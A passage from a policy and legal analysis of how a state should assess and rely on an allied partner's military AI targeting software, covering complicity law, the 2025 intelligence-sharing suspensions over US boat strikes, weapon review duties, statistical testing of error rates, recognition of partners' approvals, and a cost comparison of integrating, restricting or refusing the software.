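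Human rights law may also set a lower threshold for fault. Milanovic argues that for serious violations a state can be at fault for consciously taking a risk, even if it was uncertain what its partner would do. The rule is unsettled, but the right to life is an obvious place to apply it.

Other rules may apply if C supplies the detector itself. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a member may not authorise an arms transfer if it knows the recipient will use the weapons for war crimes, and it must assess the risk of serious violations before authorising other exports. Boutin thinks the treaty arguably covers AI built for use in weapons.

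### Intelligence for the boat strikes

Governments faced these questions in late 2025 over a partner's conduct that did not involve AI. On 2 September American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people, and more strikes followed. Britain had for years helped the United States find such boats so that the Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews, but the same information could now be used to kill the people on board.

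In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats with the United States more than a month earlier. Its sources said that British officials considered US strikes on the boats illegal and did not want to be complicit (Bertrand, 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*). Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for lethal strikes.

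Britain has not confirmed the suspension. In the House of Lords on 11 December, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that the British and American foreign ministers had both dismissed the reports (Parallel Parliament, *United States*, 2025). He also said twice that Britain was not involved in the strikes. When another peer cited British principles against sharing intelligence that leads to extrajudicial killing, Hanson replied that Britain would retain its legal responsibilities (transcript on Westminster Brief). The account of a suspension therefore rests on unnamed sources, though it fits those principles.

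Colombia's suspension was public but brief. President Gustavo Petro ordered his security forces to stop sharing intelligence with American agencies until the attacks ended (O'Boyle, 2025, *Colombia president orders suspension of intelligence sharing with US*). Within days, the interior minister blamed a "misinterpretation" by the press and some officials (Aranguren Hernández, 2025, *Colombia backtracks on intelligence sharing suspension with US*). By 28 November, the head of Colombian intelligence was describing the exchange of intelligence as "completely fluid" (TRT World, 2025, *Colombia operates 'hand in hand' with CIA despite disputes*).

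The Netherlands moved more slowly. In October, the heads of its two intelligence services said they were sharing less with the United States and deciding case by case (DutchNews, *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US*, 2025). They cited the politicisation of intelligence and human rights violations in general, not the American strikes on Venezuelan boats. Dutch officials also repeatedly asked Washington for the legal basis of the strikes and received no satisfactory explanation (Curaçao Chronicle, *Kingdom Weighs Legal and Diplomatic Risks as U.S. Operations Against Venezuela Expand*, 2025). In December the foreign minister, David van Weel, called the American justification insufficient but refused to condemn the attacks (Curaçao Chronicle, *Dutch Cabinet Declines to Condemn U.S. Strikes on Venezuelan Boats*, 2025).

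In January 2026 the Dutch defence minister withdrew a naval ship from the joint counter-drug mission. He said the navy would no longer take part in missions that used military force outside Dutch jurisdiction, according to DutchNews (2026). Talks with Washington on sharing information were to continue. The United States has counter-narcotics aircraft at bases on Curaçao and Aruba, under agreements from 2000 and 2001. If one of those aircraft found a boat for a lethal strike, the Netherlands might still be contributing to the strike through the base.

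### Were the suspensions legally necessary?

The Trump administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. In an armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. The White House says the strikes comply fully with the law of armed conflict.

The legal scholars Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman reject this in Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires intense, protracted violence and an organised armed opponent. They argue that drug smuggling is not armed violence and that groups such as Tren de Aragua do not appear to have the organised forces required. Human rights law therefore governs the strikes, and it permits lethal force only as a last resort against a grave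 threat to life. The United States had long stopped drug boats by boarding them, so killing the crews was not necessary.

They then go through the elements of complicity. Sharing a boat's location can contribute directly to an attack on it. All the partners have the same duty not to take life arbitrarily, under customary law and, mostly, under treaties. The United States had carried out about 20 strikes by then and announced that it would continue, so no partner could plausibly claim ignorance. They conclude that a state whose intelligence facilitates one of these killings is itself violating international law, even under the demanding test in Article 16.

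The argument is persuasive for boat locations. It is weaker for information less directly connected to an attack, such as a report on a cartel's bank accounts. It also depends on the knowledge test. Under the strictest version of the intent test, Britain could have kept sending coordinates because it wanted the crews arrested. That result seems hard to defend once a partner has shown how it will use the coordinates.

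A later British statement is less convincing. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that "the legality of US actions is a matter for the US", according to Westminster Brief. A state that helps cannot leave the question of legality to its partner, because its own responsibility depends on the answer, though Britain may prefer not to criticise an ally in public. The same minister gave a better defence on the contribution element, saying that Britain had no involvement and kept its exchange officers apart from American personnel during specific operations.

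Yet the Ministry of Defence later confirmed that Royal Navy personnel had served on American warships in the Caribbean between September and December 2025. It would not say how many, on which ships or in what jobs, according to AOAV's *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes*. Although the disclosure does not show that any of them took part in an attack, it shows why a list of contributions should include people as well as data. The question still matters because the strikes have continued. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported that another American strike killed six people on 30 November 2026.

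The chance of a court ruling against any of these governments is fairly small. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states in it have accepted its jurisdiction, and it will not decide a case that would require it to rule on the conduct of an absent state. A claim that Britain helped with unlawful American strikes would face the second obstacle. A challenge is more likely in national courts or the European Court of Human Rights. But officials have to follow the law even when nobody can sue, and soldiers may worry about being personally charged with crimes.

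### What a partner's promise is worth

Canada's condition is close to a diplomatic assurance, which is one government's promise to another about how it will behave. An assurance can matter in law because it affects what the helper has reason to expect. Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman doubt that an assurance would lower the risk enough in the boat cases, because the partners already know what the United States does with such information.

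The European Court of Human Rights has considered assurances mainly in deportation cases. In *Othman v. United Kingdom* (2012) it asked, among other things, how specific the assurances were, who had given them, whether the state had kept similar ones before, and whether anyone could check that it was keeping these. These are also sensible questions to ask about a military partner's assurances, though the setting is different.

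A promise to use intelligence "lawfully" fails the first of them. The US government considers the boat strikes lawful, so it could keep that promise and continue them. A promise not to use Canadian intelligence to choose boats for attack is much better, because it does not depend on the two governments agreeing about the law. It is still hard to verify, because a boat's position can be used for an arrest or a missile strike, and another agency may receive it without the condition attached.

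The same applies to AI, where a promise of "appropriate" human review is too vague to check. If A promises that an officer will watch at least two minutes of video before each strike, C can ask for the logs. C would still have to consider A's record. If A broke its last promise, C knows that and cannot easily ignore it.

### Does knowing the error rate count?

Suppose C sends drone video to A, whose detector finds targets that A then attacks. C has read A's test report and knows how often the detector is wrong. Does C know that it is helping with a violation?

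Knowing A's error rate does not by itself mean that C knows A will break the law. If 98% of the objects A attacks after careful review are real military targets, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%. C can therefore be almost certain that A will eventually hit the wrong target. But a mistake made after proper checks is generally not a violation, so foreseeing one is not the same as knowing of a violation. If it were, almost no country could lawfully help another in a long war, with or without AI.

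What matters is how A deals with its errors. In the earlier example, A's detector produced 293 nominations, of which only 32% were right. The same list can have very different legal consequences for C:

| What C knows about A's use of the list | What C probably knows in law |
|---|---|
| A's officers watch the video and reject doubtful targets | Some mistakes will get through, but C does not know of any coming violation |
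| A attacks everything on the list without further checks | A will violate its duty to verify targets, and most of its strikes will hit the wrong thing |
| A says it checks, but keeps hitting the same kind of farm vehicle | A's checks are not working, and each repetition makes this harder to deny |
| C suspects a problem and has decided not to ask | On Milanovic's reading, C may be treated as if it knew |

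In the second row, A may break the law by failing to verify the target, even if it hits a real launcher. The laws of war also require a force to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt, and there is a great deal of doubt when a label is wrong two times out of three.

The third row covers a foreseeable pattern. Boutin discusses a coalition member that supplies AI-based targeting support to a partner, which then attacks without adequate human approval. The supplier becomes responsible once it learns of the wrongful conduct, for instance through recurrent targeting mistakes. No rule sets how many mistakes are enough, and A's response to the first few matters more. C can reasonably keep helping if A found the fault and stopped using the detector in snow, but if A changed nothing, C will struggle to claim that it didn't foresee the next mistaken strike.

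Some systems cannot be used lawfully in certain settings. A loitering weapon that cannot distinguish an ambulance from an army truck has no lawful use in a town, however carefully an officer launches it. C would not need to wait for a pattern there, because knowing the design and the planned use would be enough. The same weapon might be lawful against warships on the open sea, so C's lawyers need to assess the setting as well as the weapon.

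Wanting to limit what it knows about a partner is a bad reason for a government not to compare standards. Avoiding the question may itself count as fault under Article 16, and under the wider reading of the Geneva Conventions it is enough that C should have known. A government that asks can also act on the answer.

Some scholars have suggested strict liability for military AI, which would make a state pay for harm however careful it had been. Victims would then not have to argue about what the state knew. Boutin notes that states would have to adopt new rules first.

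### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The state may therefore conclude that a weapon is lawful only under certain conditions, such as never being used near a town. A state can break this duty before the weapon has hurt anyone or caused any damage.

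Boutin argues that decision-support software can fall under Article 36 as a means or method of warfare. The argument is strongest for software that nominates targets, since it would be odd to review a guided bomb but not the system that determines where it should go. Not all states accept this, so A may never have reviewed its detector.

C's obligations are less clear if it never buys A's detector and only receives the detector's labels. C has arguably adopted a new method of warfare if its officers may now approve strikes based on those labels. Even if a court disagreed, C would still have to take precautions in each attack, so a review would be useful. A's own review is helpful evidence but cannot replace C's, because A's lawyers applied A's obligations to the use A had in mind, which may have been in different terrain, such as a desert.

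Boutin concludes that developers and buyers must test whether a system can comply with the law. Principles such as proportionality may be impossible to write as code. If the system can't comply, they must either stop or change the arrangement so that people do the part the software can't. C, for example, could use A's detector to decide where to point a camera and have its own analysts identify the targets.

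### The duty to investigate

Abdul Hanan, an Afghan, lost two sons aged 12 and 8 in the Kunduz airstrike. German prosecutors closed their investigation in April 2010 after concluding that Colonel Klein believed only insurgents were at the tankers. Hanan took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the investigation had been inadequate.

In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate even though the deaths happened in Afghanistan under a NATO-led mission. One reason was that Germany had kept exclusive power to prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes. The court found unanimously that Germany had met its duty. The prosecutors had substantial evidence of what Klein knew, including recordings of the radio traffic with the American pilots and thermal images from the aircraft. The court did not decide whether the strike itself was lawful.

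A European government that sends forces abroad on terms similar to Germany's should expect the duty to investigate to apply. Sharing the operation with allies, or acting on someone else's information, will not remove that duty. It will not apply in the same way to every strike abroad, because the court relied on features specific to Germany's position.

The central question about Klein was what he believed and why. If C's officer approved the strike on the truck because of a label on a map, C's prosecutors would have to ask the same question about that officer. Much of the evidence would be in A's records, which A might have deleted or classified. C must take the steps reasonably open to it but need not guarantee a result, and it will look careless if it never arranged to get the records. Its lawyers should agree on access with A before C's officers start relying on the labels.

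## Testing a partner's system before relying on it

C's officers should not act on labels from A's detector until C knows roughly how often the labels are wrong where the two forces will operate. A can offer several kinds of evidence about this, and their value depends mostly on who chose the test cases, who scored the answers and which version of the software was tested.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

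The table starts with the strongest kind.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | What to ask for if secrecy blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's own test | How often this version is wrong on cases that C chose | C may lack images, time or access to the software | A blind test on A's computers, with an observer from C |
| A joint test | How the software performs when both forces' people and networks are using it | The organisers may choose easy conditions | A joint test on unclassified data, with a small repeat on real data by cleared staff |
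| A's test records | How a particular version did in conditions that A chose | A may show only its best results | Counts of trials and failures by terrain and weather, without sensor details |
| A certificate | That somebody followed a known procedure | The procedure may not measure errors at all | The name of the procedure, the version it covered and the expiry date |
| A supplier's claim | That the supplier will put a number in writing | The supplier chose the test and wants the sale | The test behind the number; without it, C should ignore the number |

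This order is only a default, because thorough records of A's winter trials are better evidence than an afternoon of C testing the detector on 50 images.

A may refuse to hand over its detector because the software could reveal what its sensors can see. The two countries can still run a blind test. C collects images from the planned theatre and has its own analysts record what each one shows, without showing A the answers in advance. A keeps the software and runs it on the images while C's observer watches, then gives C the detector's labels to score. The observer should also confirm that A's forces use the version tested. If C's images are secret too, a tester from a third country that both trust could hold the images and run the software.

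Only a joint test shows what people do with an AI system's output. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recommends giving the same inputs to several units in a coalition exercise and comparing their responses. NATO officials at the Sigonella air station in Sicily have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems. One unit might therefore fire on a recommendation while another, with the same drone feed, waits for a person to review it, yet a test of the software alone would give both units the same score.

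### How many trials C needs

Ruling out rare failures takes far more trials than most people expect. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

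*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, C can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system with a higher failure rate could still pass all 3,000 trials, but it would do so less than 5% of the time.

If one trial fails, C has to add the chance of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, to the left side of the first equation. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so C needs about 4,700 trials to reach the same conclusion. A cannot just repair the fault and keep the other results, because the repair may have broken something else.

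| Failure rate that C wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 | About 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

Which row applies depends on how often C will use the system. At the pace of the first American strikes on Iran, which was more than 1,000 targets in a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one failure a day.

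Some failures are too rare for this method. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq. If those errors had occurred at random, a test on 3,000 friendly flights would have had about an 86% chance of producing no errors. An engineer who read the Patriot's very broad criteria for recognising a missile might have spotted the danger much sooner. C should ask to see settings like these as well as test results.

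Demonstrations have the opposite problem because they involve so few trials. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe's counter-drone*, describes a May 2026 demonstration in which a Nordic Air Defense interceptor drone hit its target on the first and third attempts but missed on the second. At the same level of confidence, those results are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 86%.

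The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose A's 3,000 trials are video frames from 30 flights. If the detector gets all the frames from a flight right or all of them wrong, C has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The trials must also resemble the planned operation. If A ran 2,900 trials in desert and 100 in snow, all without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow alone is 3%.

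C should also ask how many test series A ran. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets through 3,000 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. If A ran ten such series and showed C only the best one, C would see no failures about 40% of the time.

Common errors take much less testing to measure than rare ones. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless vehicles should produce about 20 false alarms in a test on 1,000 of them, while one that flags 0.5% should produce about five. C can tell these two detectors apart fairly reliably with 1,000 well-chosen images.

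### When a good result stops applying

Strictly, C's count of clean trials goes back to zero whenever somebody changes the model. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Another adjustment could do as much harm, and the supplier may still describe it as an improvement.

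A test on stored images is easy to repeat. C can keep the images and answers from its first test and repeat the test on each new version, provided that A tells it about the update. The supplier must not see the images, because it could train the model on them. C should also add new images regularly, because the original set only tests whether the software still handles older cases.

Stored images are less useful when the forces move. Error-free results in the Gulf are weak evidence of how the system will perform in the Baltic in January, so C needs local images. It can start with 300 before paying for a longer series. If the system gets all 300 right, that is enough to show a failure rate below about 1%.

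The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the next case is a random draw from the same kind of cases as those tested, and an enemy can make that assumption false. An enemy who notices that the detector misses launchers under a certain type of netting will put that netting on every launcher. A failure that was rare in testing could then become the usual result in that sector. People whose job is to fool the system should therefore run part of any test, and every result should have an expiry date.

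Developers often respond to a new enemy tactic by updating the system, which invalidates earlier test results. Kreps describes how the developers of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone, satellite and other sensor data, sent changes to units in days instead of months. No country could repeat thousands of field trials at that rate, but a country could rerun stored trials overnight and save field trials for larger changes.

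### Accepting another country's approval

C may want to avoid repeating tests that somebody else has already done. Military aviation has a well-developed method for this. Each country has an airworthiness authority that decides whether military aircraft are safe to fly, and the European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025) sets out how one authority can recognise another. The authorities face a problem much like C's, because they may use different standards and processes and accept different levels of risk. None can safely accept another's work without checking it, and the only way to make an informed judgement is to "look and compare".

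The authority seeking recognition answers many questions about its legal powers, its inspections, its oversight of manufacturers and its certification of aircraft. It must give detailed evidence for each safety goal, because a "yes" or a reference to a long document is not enough. The other authority studies the answers and sends a team to check them on site. The team lists the goals that the applicant does not meet and decides which shortfalls are tolerable. If the result is good enough, the assessing authority issues a certificate with a stated scope, and the two authorities sign arrangements to deal with the remaining problems. The recognised authority must report significant changes, including a serious loss of qualified staff, and both authorities should review the recognition about every four years.

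Recognition is based on a comparison that takes only three or four days, because it leaves out the quality of the partner's certification code, which would take months to assess. Each country remains responsible for safety, and an authority takes on no liability when another one uses its certificates. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, warns that officials must still analyse a recognised partner's work before using it. Recognition can also be one-way, so C could recognise A's authority without asking for recognition in return. NATO and the air forces of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have versions based on the same process.

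Maven Smart System NATO went through a different procedure, in which NATO's Security Accreditation Board decided for the whole alliance whether the system was secure enough to run on NATO's classified network. CSET reports that initial accreditation took six months and full approval took a year, while accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. Full accreditation is a separate achievement from technical capability, and the Joint Warfare Centre reported the two separately.

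Colonel David, the head of NATO's Maven task force, said the decision gave "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything". That authorization concerns security, such as whether an intruder could get in, not accuracy. An officer who hears that the system has "full accreditation" should check its recommendations as carefully as before.

David told AFCEA's 2026 conference in Brussels that his team had connected 15 other systems to the platform in less than a year. Users had built fewer than 50 new applications on it, but he expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that he later said NATO controls all software revisions and updates. That control is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often a new application is wrong, so C should ask which ones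 its officers will see and who measured their errors.

Airworthiness recognition is the better model for judging accuracy because C sees the evidence and keeps the decision, but it would be harder to apply to AI. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* pointed out that no master set of test data exists for measuring AI's general performance and that NATO has no way to enforce AI standards. Many partners may also have no independent body that tests military AI, which would leave C with no authority to recognise. A review every four years is also far too infrequent for software that changes every week.

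NATO is developing a closer equivalent for systems that detect and stop drones. Its *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) promised "innovation badges" for new products that have passed tests. According to the UK Defence Journal, the badge is an assurance mark, not a formal certification. It rates a system from one to ten in each of several situations, such as guarding a border or protecting a convoy. Observers from NATO's other test ranges attend so that results from Latvia and Italy are comparable. The badge applies to the configuration tested, and significant changes reduce its validity. NATO planned a first pilot for September 2026 and was still negotiating with its members over how large a change would require a new test.

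In November 2026 NATO also opened an online catalogue from which allies can buy counter-drone systems. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that it began with 16 systems from five companies, matched to four situations. The catalogue describes its convoy as up to 300 metres long and moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour. That is much more useful than "tested in realistic conditions", because a buyer with a longer or faster convoy can see that the result may not apply. The buyer should still ask how many trials were run, since a score of eight out of ten means little if the system faced only five drones.

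### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 measured

Recent trials produced impressive figures for speed but much weaker evidence about errors. The best-documented trials are from a US Air Force series called DASH, held in Las Vegas, in which companies spend about two weeks building AI tools and then compare them with human staff.

The second DASH experiment, in the summer of 2025, compared software with a human team at choosing an aircraft and weapon for a given target. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. According to Air University's account, the software was about as accurate as people,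 and two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. For the 3/*n* rule, *n* is closer to 20 than to 6,000 here, because software that ignores cloud will probably get many solutions to the same problem wrong.

American, Canadian and British personnel took part in the third experiment that September, planning responses to problems such as an airstrike or a damaged home base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the humans' plans, which took about 19 minutes each.

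Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the humans unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, so 48% probably understates what an experienced staff would achieve in its own field. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use. In an operation, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

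The experiment also left out most of the weather. Organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. This was a serious omission, because cloud had caused mistakes only a few months earlier. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans the Air Force scored, so C can't put an upper bound on the error rate. The series continued in May 2026 with a larger wargame, which DefenseScoop says showed that AI tools can significantly improve the Air Force's command and control.

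NATO first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. Colonel David expected the next one, STEADFAST DUEL 2025, to be the "first real test" for NATO's operational command, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). In the 2026 exercise before full capability, the centre tested how Maven automated exercise scripts and the opposing force's responses. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes similar work, in which Maven drafts the storyline and the events that participants must react to.

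Such exercises can show that the software runs, that headquarters can connect to it and that staff find it useful, but not how often it recommends the wrong target. To learn that, the organisers would need a list of true targets and a larger number of harmless objects, and would have to count how often the system misses a target or recommends a harmless object. Kreps adds that exercises may overstate how ready a system is if they lack the stress and unpredictability of facing a real enemy. C could ask for the next exercise to include jamming, false inputs and a broken data link.

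### Testing while a war is going on

An ally under attack can't wait for 3,000 trials and may not be able to afford them. Ruitenberg cites an analyst who advises investors to look for counter-drone systems that cost less than $30,000 per engagement. Even at $30,000 each, 3,000 test shots would cost $90 million, and with $1 million interceptors they would cost $3 billion. Requiring full tests could exclude small countries, as well as Ukraine, which built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and has more experience with them than almost anyone.

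Ukraine faces this problem in aviation. It has adopted European airworthiness rules, but its deputy defence minister, Oleksandr Kozenko, reported in conference slides from the European Defence Agency (2025) that full maintenance capability under them was at least three years away. He put survival first, writing that "to transform we need to survive". NATO has accepted part of this argument. In its adoption plan, it aims to test and integrate new products within 12 months and tells allies to accept more risk at the early stages.

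The objection is strong for live missile tests but much weaker for software tests. C can replay recorded flights through an air defence system's identification software without launching anything, and 3,000 recordings cost far less than 3,000 interceptors. A country at war may also have better evidence than a peacetime laboratory, if its crews record misses as carefully as hits.

When full evidence isn't available, C can approve a system in stages. Military aviation has similar arrangements, such as Britain's "Clearance with Limited Evidence" and "Operational Emergency Clearance". European authorities drafted guidance in 2025 that leaves the peacetime rules in place during a crisis, lists temporary exceptions and explains how to return to full compliance. Airbus's wartime guidance for its A400M transport plane normally allows two flights and six hours to move a damaged aircraft out of danger,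 without any military mission. Airbus extended the safety analysis to three flights and ten hours at customers' request. Its battle damage manual also covers short deployments of 28 flights and 100 hours. The commander or another national authority decides whether to fly.

C could treat A's detector in the same way. The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Harmless local vehicles tested without a false alarm | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | What C approves |
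|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Using the detector to decide where to point a camera |
| 300 | About 1% | Showing its labels on C's map as unconfirmed, for analysts to check against video |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Letting officers count a label as one piece of evidence for a strike |

Each stage can supply evidence for the next, because the analysts can record whether each label was right. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless vehicles would almost certainly fail before it reached 300, and C would learn this without bombing anyone. C should run a separate test on real launchers, since a detector that never flags anything would pass this one.

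Staged approval answers the objection well only if the early limits hold. Commanders who grow used to a system will want to use it for more, and an emergency clearance can easily outlast the emergency. Each approval should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless a named officer reviews the new results and renews it.

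## Deciding whether to integrate, restrict or refuse

Tests can measure how often A's detector is wrong, but C has to decide how much error to accept for the sake of working with A. It must decide this separately for each possible use of A's software. C's lawyers first remove every option that the law forbids. Its planners then compare the remaining options by expected harm, lost capability, difficulty of reversal, and effect on A's conduct.

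### Remove the illegal options first

The legal check has to come before the steps that weigh drawbacks against benefits, because a big enough benefit can make almost anything look worthwhile. Suppose A proposes that C's aircraft attack everything on A's list without further checks. This might destroy launchers faster than any other arrangement, but C would break its duty to verify targets. C should reject the proposal before anyone estimates how many launchers it would destroy.

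Lawyers will often approve an option with conditions. For example, they might approve strikes based on A's labels if C's analysts watch the video first. The condition then becomes part of the option, and the time it takes the analysts counts as a drawback. If the planned pace leaves no time to watch the video, C can't meet the condition and has to drop this option as well.

C's own policies need different treatment because a minister can change them. If a rule requires ten minutes of review per target, the comparison should show what C loses by following it and which errors it prevents. The minister can then keep the rule or change it openly, which is better than a planner quietly working around it.

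Refusing can raise legal problems too. A treaty that obliges C to defend A probably doesn't oblige C to use A's software, but disconnecting during an attack might leave C unable to give the help it promised.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative figures and assumes that the lawyers have left all three options open for a year-long operation. C estimates how many serious incidents to expect under each option, such as a strike on the wrong target or an attack on friendly forces. An estimate of 0.30 means about three incidents in ten such operations. C also estimates what it would lose by cooperating less, and measures both kinds of loss on a scale where one serious incident counts as 100.

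| Option | Expected incidents | Cost of incidents | Cost of lost cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate | 0.30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Restrict | 0.08 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Refuse | 0.03 | 3 | 40 | 43 |

Refusing does not bring the incidents down to zero, because A still operates nearby and its weapons can still reach C's forces.

Restricting is cheapest here, but that depends on how much an incident costs. If an incident costs *L*, integrating costs 0.30*L*, restricting costs 0.08*L* + 10, and refusing costs 0.03*L* + 40. Integrating and restricting cost the same when *L* = 10 / 0.22, or about 45. Restricting and refusing cost the same when *L* = 30 / 0.05 = 600. C should therefore integrate if an incident costs less than about 45, restrict if it costs between about 45 and 600, and refuse if it costs more than 600.

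Any choice between these options weighs deaths against delays, though ministers may dislike putting both on one scale. They can set the weights without putting a monetary value on a life. A penalty of 40 for refusing means that the government considers the lost cooperation as bad as a 40% chance of one incident, and ministers can say whether they agree. They should count harm to civilians as well as to C's own soldiers. Otherwise, options that move the danger onto other people, as some of ISAF's caveats did, will look better than they are.

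### How wrong the estimates can be

C will not know any of these numbers precisely, but it can work out how much each one would have to change, with the others held fixed, before restricting was no longer the cheapest option.

| Input | C's estimate | Restricting is cheapest if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents if integrated | 0.30 | Above 0.18 |
| Incidents if restricted | 0.08 | Below 0.20 |
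| Lost cooperation if restricted | 10 | Below 22 |
| Lost cooperation if refused | 40 | Above 15 |
| Cost of an incident | 100 | Between about 45 and 600 |

The second row is reassuring because C expects the restriction to prevent almost three-quarters of the incidents, and slightly more than a third would be enough.

Two errors can together change the answer even when each is within the limits in the table. For example, if integrating would lead to 0.20 incidents and restricting would cost 15 in lost cooperation, integrating would cost 20, less than the 23 for restricting.

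The threshold of 600 is much less reliable, because it depends on the small difference between 0.08 and 0.03. Refusing can also cause incidents. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could not see the wider air picture, and a country that leaves a shared map may put its own aircraft in the same position. If refusing led to 0.07 incidents rather than 0.03, the threshold would rise to 3,000. At 0.08 or more, refusing would never be better than restricting, however bad an incident was.

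Incidents that cost 100 on average can vary widely in cost. Suppose nine out of ten cost 20 and the tenth costs 820. If the restriction prevents only the smaller ones, the incident rate still falls from 0.30 to 0.08, but restricting now costs about 36 in total, compared with 30 for integrating. C should check that a restriction prevents the incidents it fears most.

More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose C thinks the rate under integration is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50, and that a restriction would prevent the same share of incidents either way. If the rate is 0.10, a perfect test would let C integrate, with a loss of 10 units instead of about 12.7. If it is 0.50, C would restrict, as it already planned to. The test is therefore worth about 1.3 units on average, and C shouldn't delay a useful connection for long to get it. A test that might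 uncover a fault A can repair is worth more.

### What would be hard to undo

The totals leave out what C would lose by reversing its decision. Suppose C has a one-in-five chance of having to disconnect during the year, and would lose 30 units by disconnecting after full integration but only 5 after a restricted connection. That adds an expected loss of 6 units to integrating and 1 unit to restricting.

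Integration becomes hard to reverse when C gets rid of the people who used to do the work. An army that replaces a 2,000-person targeting staff with 20 people and a software platform can't rehire the other 1,980 in a week. A useful test, from *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), is whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. If it could, because C has kept its analysts or can switch to another model, integrating is much less risky.

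Refusal can also be hard to reverse. In the 1980s New Zealand barred nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships, and the United States suspended security cooperation under their alliance. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the United States then classed the country as a friend instead of an ally and required a special waiver for any military cooperation. A dispute over one kind of ship had affected the whole security relationship. Before refusing, C should ask whether A would respond similarly.

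### A different answer for each function

Integrating makes sense when C's own tests have gone well, people can spot errors before anyone gets hurt, and A reports changes to its software. Restricting makes sense when the danger comes mostly from one function and C can enforce the limit. If B's platform mixes A's labels with everyone else's so that C cannot tell them apart, C cannot enforce the restriction and has to choose between integrating and refusing. The case for refusing is strongest when A won't answer questions, a single error could be catastrophic, and C has another way to do the job.

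These facts vary more between functions than between partners. In the earlier example, only 32% of the nominations from A's detector were right. That is far too few for choosing what to bomb, but enough for sounding a warning siren. If a rocket launcher may be within range, spending 20 minutes in a shelter is a small inconvenience and could save many lives, even if two alarms out of three are false.

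| Function | What an error does | Usual choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Garbles a message, though the listener can often ask again | Integrate, with a human interpreter for orders to open or cease fire | The software handles one of the languages badly |
| Logistics | Sends fuel or parts to the wrong place | Integrate | A's network is weak, and the data would show an enemy where C's aircraft are |
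| Warning | Sends people to shelter for nothing, or misses a missile | Integrate, alongside C's own sensors | People start to ignore false alarms, or the warning triggers weapons automatically |
| Target nomination | Puts a family's truck on a target list | Restrict: use the labels to point cameras until local tests support more | Good test results and time to check would justify more access; the same error again and again would justify refusing |
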